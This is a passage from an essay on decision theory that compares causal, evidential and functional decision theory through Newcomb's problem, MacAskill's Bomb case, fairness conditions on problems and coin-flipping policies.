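In the next scene, Professor Evidentia prepares to shock Neutra with a stun gun for Neutra's own good. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would do this, and it gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that she would not. Evidentia doesn't know what happened, but the device is very accurate. If she fires, Neutra has almost certainly had no other shocks, and if she refrains, Neutra has almost certainly had twenty. Evidentia therefore wants to fire, although this can only add to whatever Neutra has already suffered. She even covers her ears when Neutra tries to tell her what happened, because she would have no reason to fire once she knew.

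Neutra thinks that both professors are irrational. But their situations have the same structure, since avoiding the outlets and firing the stun gun both correspond to one-boxing. Almost no decision theorist accepts a theory on which both professors are irrational.

If the university selected staff for suffering the fewest shocks, it would lose Causey. Selecting them for how few shocks their visitors suffered would favour Evidentia, whose visitors get about one shock each instead of twenty. Anyone who thinks the cats' success proves Causey wrong should therefore also think the visitors' low total proves Evidentia right, which is much harder to believe.

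Elga suspects that the details of the stories mislead us in at least one scene, perhaps because we half suspect that the outlets are ordinary, and he does not conclude that both theories are false. He argues that a defender of either theory should give arguments for it and also explain why the opposite intuition is so tempting.

### Acts, policies and designs

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions about the same agent. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* complains that the theory's defenders say it "gets the most utility" without making clear whether they are judging acts, agents or decision procedures. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate. She does better with rules such as not bringing out the queen too early, even though a good rule can recommend a bad move in a particular position.

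For Newcomb's problem, we can ask:

- Which act is best now, with the box closed?
- Which policy is it best to have when the predictor makes its examination?
- Which type of agent should a designer build?

A causalist can answer "two-boxing" to the first question and "one-boxing" to the second. The answer to the third depends on when the designer acts. If she acts before an accurate predictor examines the program, her decision can still influence the prediction, so under CDT she should build a one-boxer. If she first hears of the problem after the box is closed, under CDT she should build a two-boxer and collect another $1,000. An agent can also be its own designer. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* points out that a two-boxing AI able to rewrite itself would become a one-boxer if it thought about the problem early enough.

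Yudkowsky considers a decision theory defective if an agent that follows it and cares only about results would want to replace it with another. The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives an example that counts against this. A demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rationality is above some low level. Everyone would want to be less rational, whichever theory of rationality was true, but this would not make their later mistakes rational. However, the demon punishes people for how they think, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do.

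A designer who wants a successful agent may not need a new decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests changing what a CDT agent wants. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent that values its copy's points as much as its own will cooperate whatever the copy does, because cooperating gives the copy more points than the agent loses. Schwarz concedes that such an agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this situation practically never arises. In the trading example, the designer could make the agent dislike theft by more than K. The agent would then be honest under CDT, and selection by earnings could not distinguish it from an FDT agent.

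MacAskill's Bomb example shows how much the best act can differ from the best policy. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb if a predictor expected the agent to take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees a bomb in the left box and a note in which the predictor explains that it expected the agent to choose right. Under FDT, the agent should take the left box and burn to death, because an agent with that policy would almost never find a bomb there. Under CDT and EDT, it should pay the $100.

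Under almost any selection process, agents disposed to take the left box would do better. They save $100 each time and die once in 10²⁴ encounters, so the policy has the higher expected value unless an agent's life is worth more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the better result, and that any theory that denies this is implausible. The rare agent that faces a visible bomb gains nothing from other agents' success with the same policy.

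### Whether selection is a neutral judge

Selection by payoff favors agents that do well, whatever the reason. A predictor could fill the box only for agents that always choose the alphabetically first option. Such agents would spread, although their rule does badly in nearly every other problem. A predictor could also leave the box empty for any agent that reasons before choosing, whatever it chooses, and two-line scripts would then outlast every agent that reasons. Greene compares this to a trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive a flu treatment. The placebo group would do better, but that would not show that the treatment doesn't work.

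Defenders of FDT therefore restrict the contest to fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's actual or hypothetical behavior in that problem. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the outcome doesn't depend on how an agent comes to take one box. The alphabetical predictor does not qualify, and neither does Nozick's rule that agents who toss a coin find the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. Greene requires something similar of his experiments.

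Causalists could propose the stricter condition that payoffs depend only on what the agent has actually done. Yudkowsky grants that this sounds fair, and says that no agent can beat a CDT agent on such problems. Newcomb's problem fails this condition because the prediction comes before the choice. Since CDT wins under this definition of fairness and FDT supposedly wins under the other, appealing to fairness can settle the dispute only if there is an independent reason to prefer one definition.

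Yudkowsky's reason is that people do respond to predictions of one another. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's story of a man stranded in the desert. A selfish driver would have to spend $20 to rescue him, and will do it only if she expects him to pay her $100 once they are home. By then, paying will bring him no benefit. If she can judge his character and he is the sort of person who would not pay, he may die. The driver wants to make a profit, not to punish rationality, like the client who opens large accounts only for honest agents. The story gives a good reason to include predictions in a contest between agents, but it doesn't show that the man would be rational to pay after he reaches home.

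Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge a technical problem with their own condition. Suppose a game punishes anyone who performs the same act as a stored copy of an FDT agent. The payoff depends only on the act, so the game seems fair. But a deterministic FDT agent always matches its copy and loses, while an agent that follows another theory may win. An agent that chooses between two options by flipping a coin would escape punishment half the time. Intuitively, the game is unfair to the FDT agent, and they would prefer to compare its results with those of a CDT agent that faces a copy of itself. However, they have no general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

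### What a coin-flipper's success is a reason for

When the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, one-boxers outlast coin-flippers, which outlast agents that reason from dominance. If outlasting others made a choice rational, tossing a coin would be rational in a population of coin-flippers and dominance reasoners, but would stop being rational once a mutation introduced one-boxers, even though the coin-flippers' own situation had not changed.

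Even when a random policy beats both fixed ones, the way the coin lands is not a reason to take one box or two. For example, when the agent tosses two coins against a predictor with a cut-off at one half, the predictor knows the odds but not the result. The agent therefore learns nothing from the result about what is in the box, and the value of the small prize stays the same. If the agent had a good reason to take both boxes before the toss, it still has that reason when the result is to take one.

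The agent won the large prize because its odds were favourable when the predictor examined it. That gives a designer a reason to build an agent that obeys its coins. It may also give the agent a reason to obey them, if good policies justify the acts they prescribe, as Greene and the defenders of FDT believe. But that reason would support two-boxing just as strongly if the coins selected it.

In Death in Damascus, even a single agent can benefit from tossing a coin if Death cannot foresee the result, and Greene concludes that a theory judged by its results should recommend paying for the coin. But the coin gives the agent no reason to prefer the city it picks. If Death is equally likely to be in either place, a buyer whose coin picks Aleppo would be just as safe in Damascus. The same is true of individuals who share the weather, once the population has reached the best mixture. An individual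 can then expect the same number of offspring, relative to everyone else's, from either act, so the coin only breaks a tie. The two acts are not tied in Newcomb's problem, and an agent that obeys the coin when it picks one-boxing gives up $1,000.
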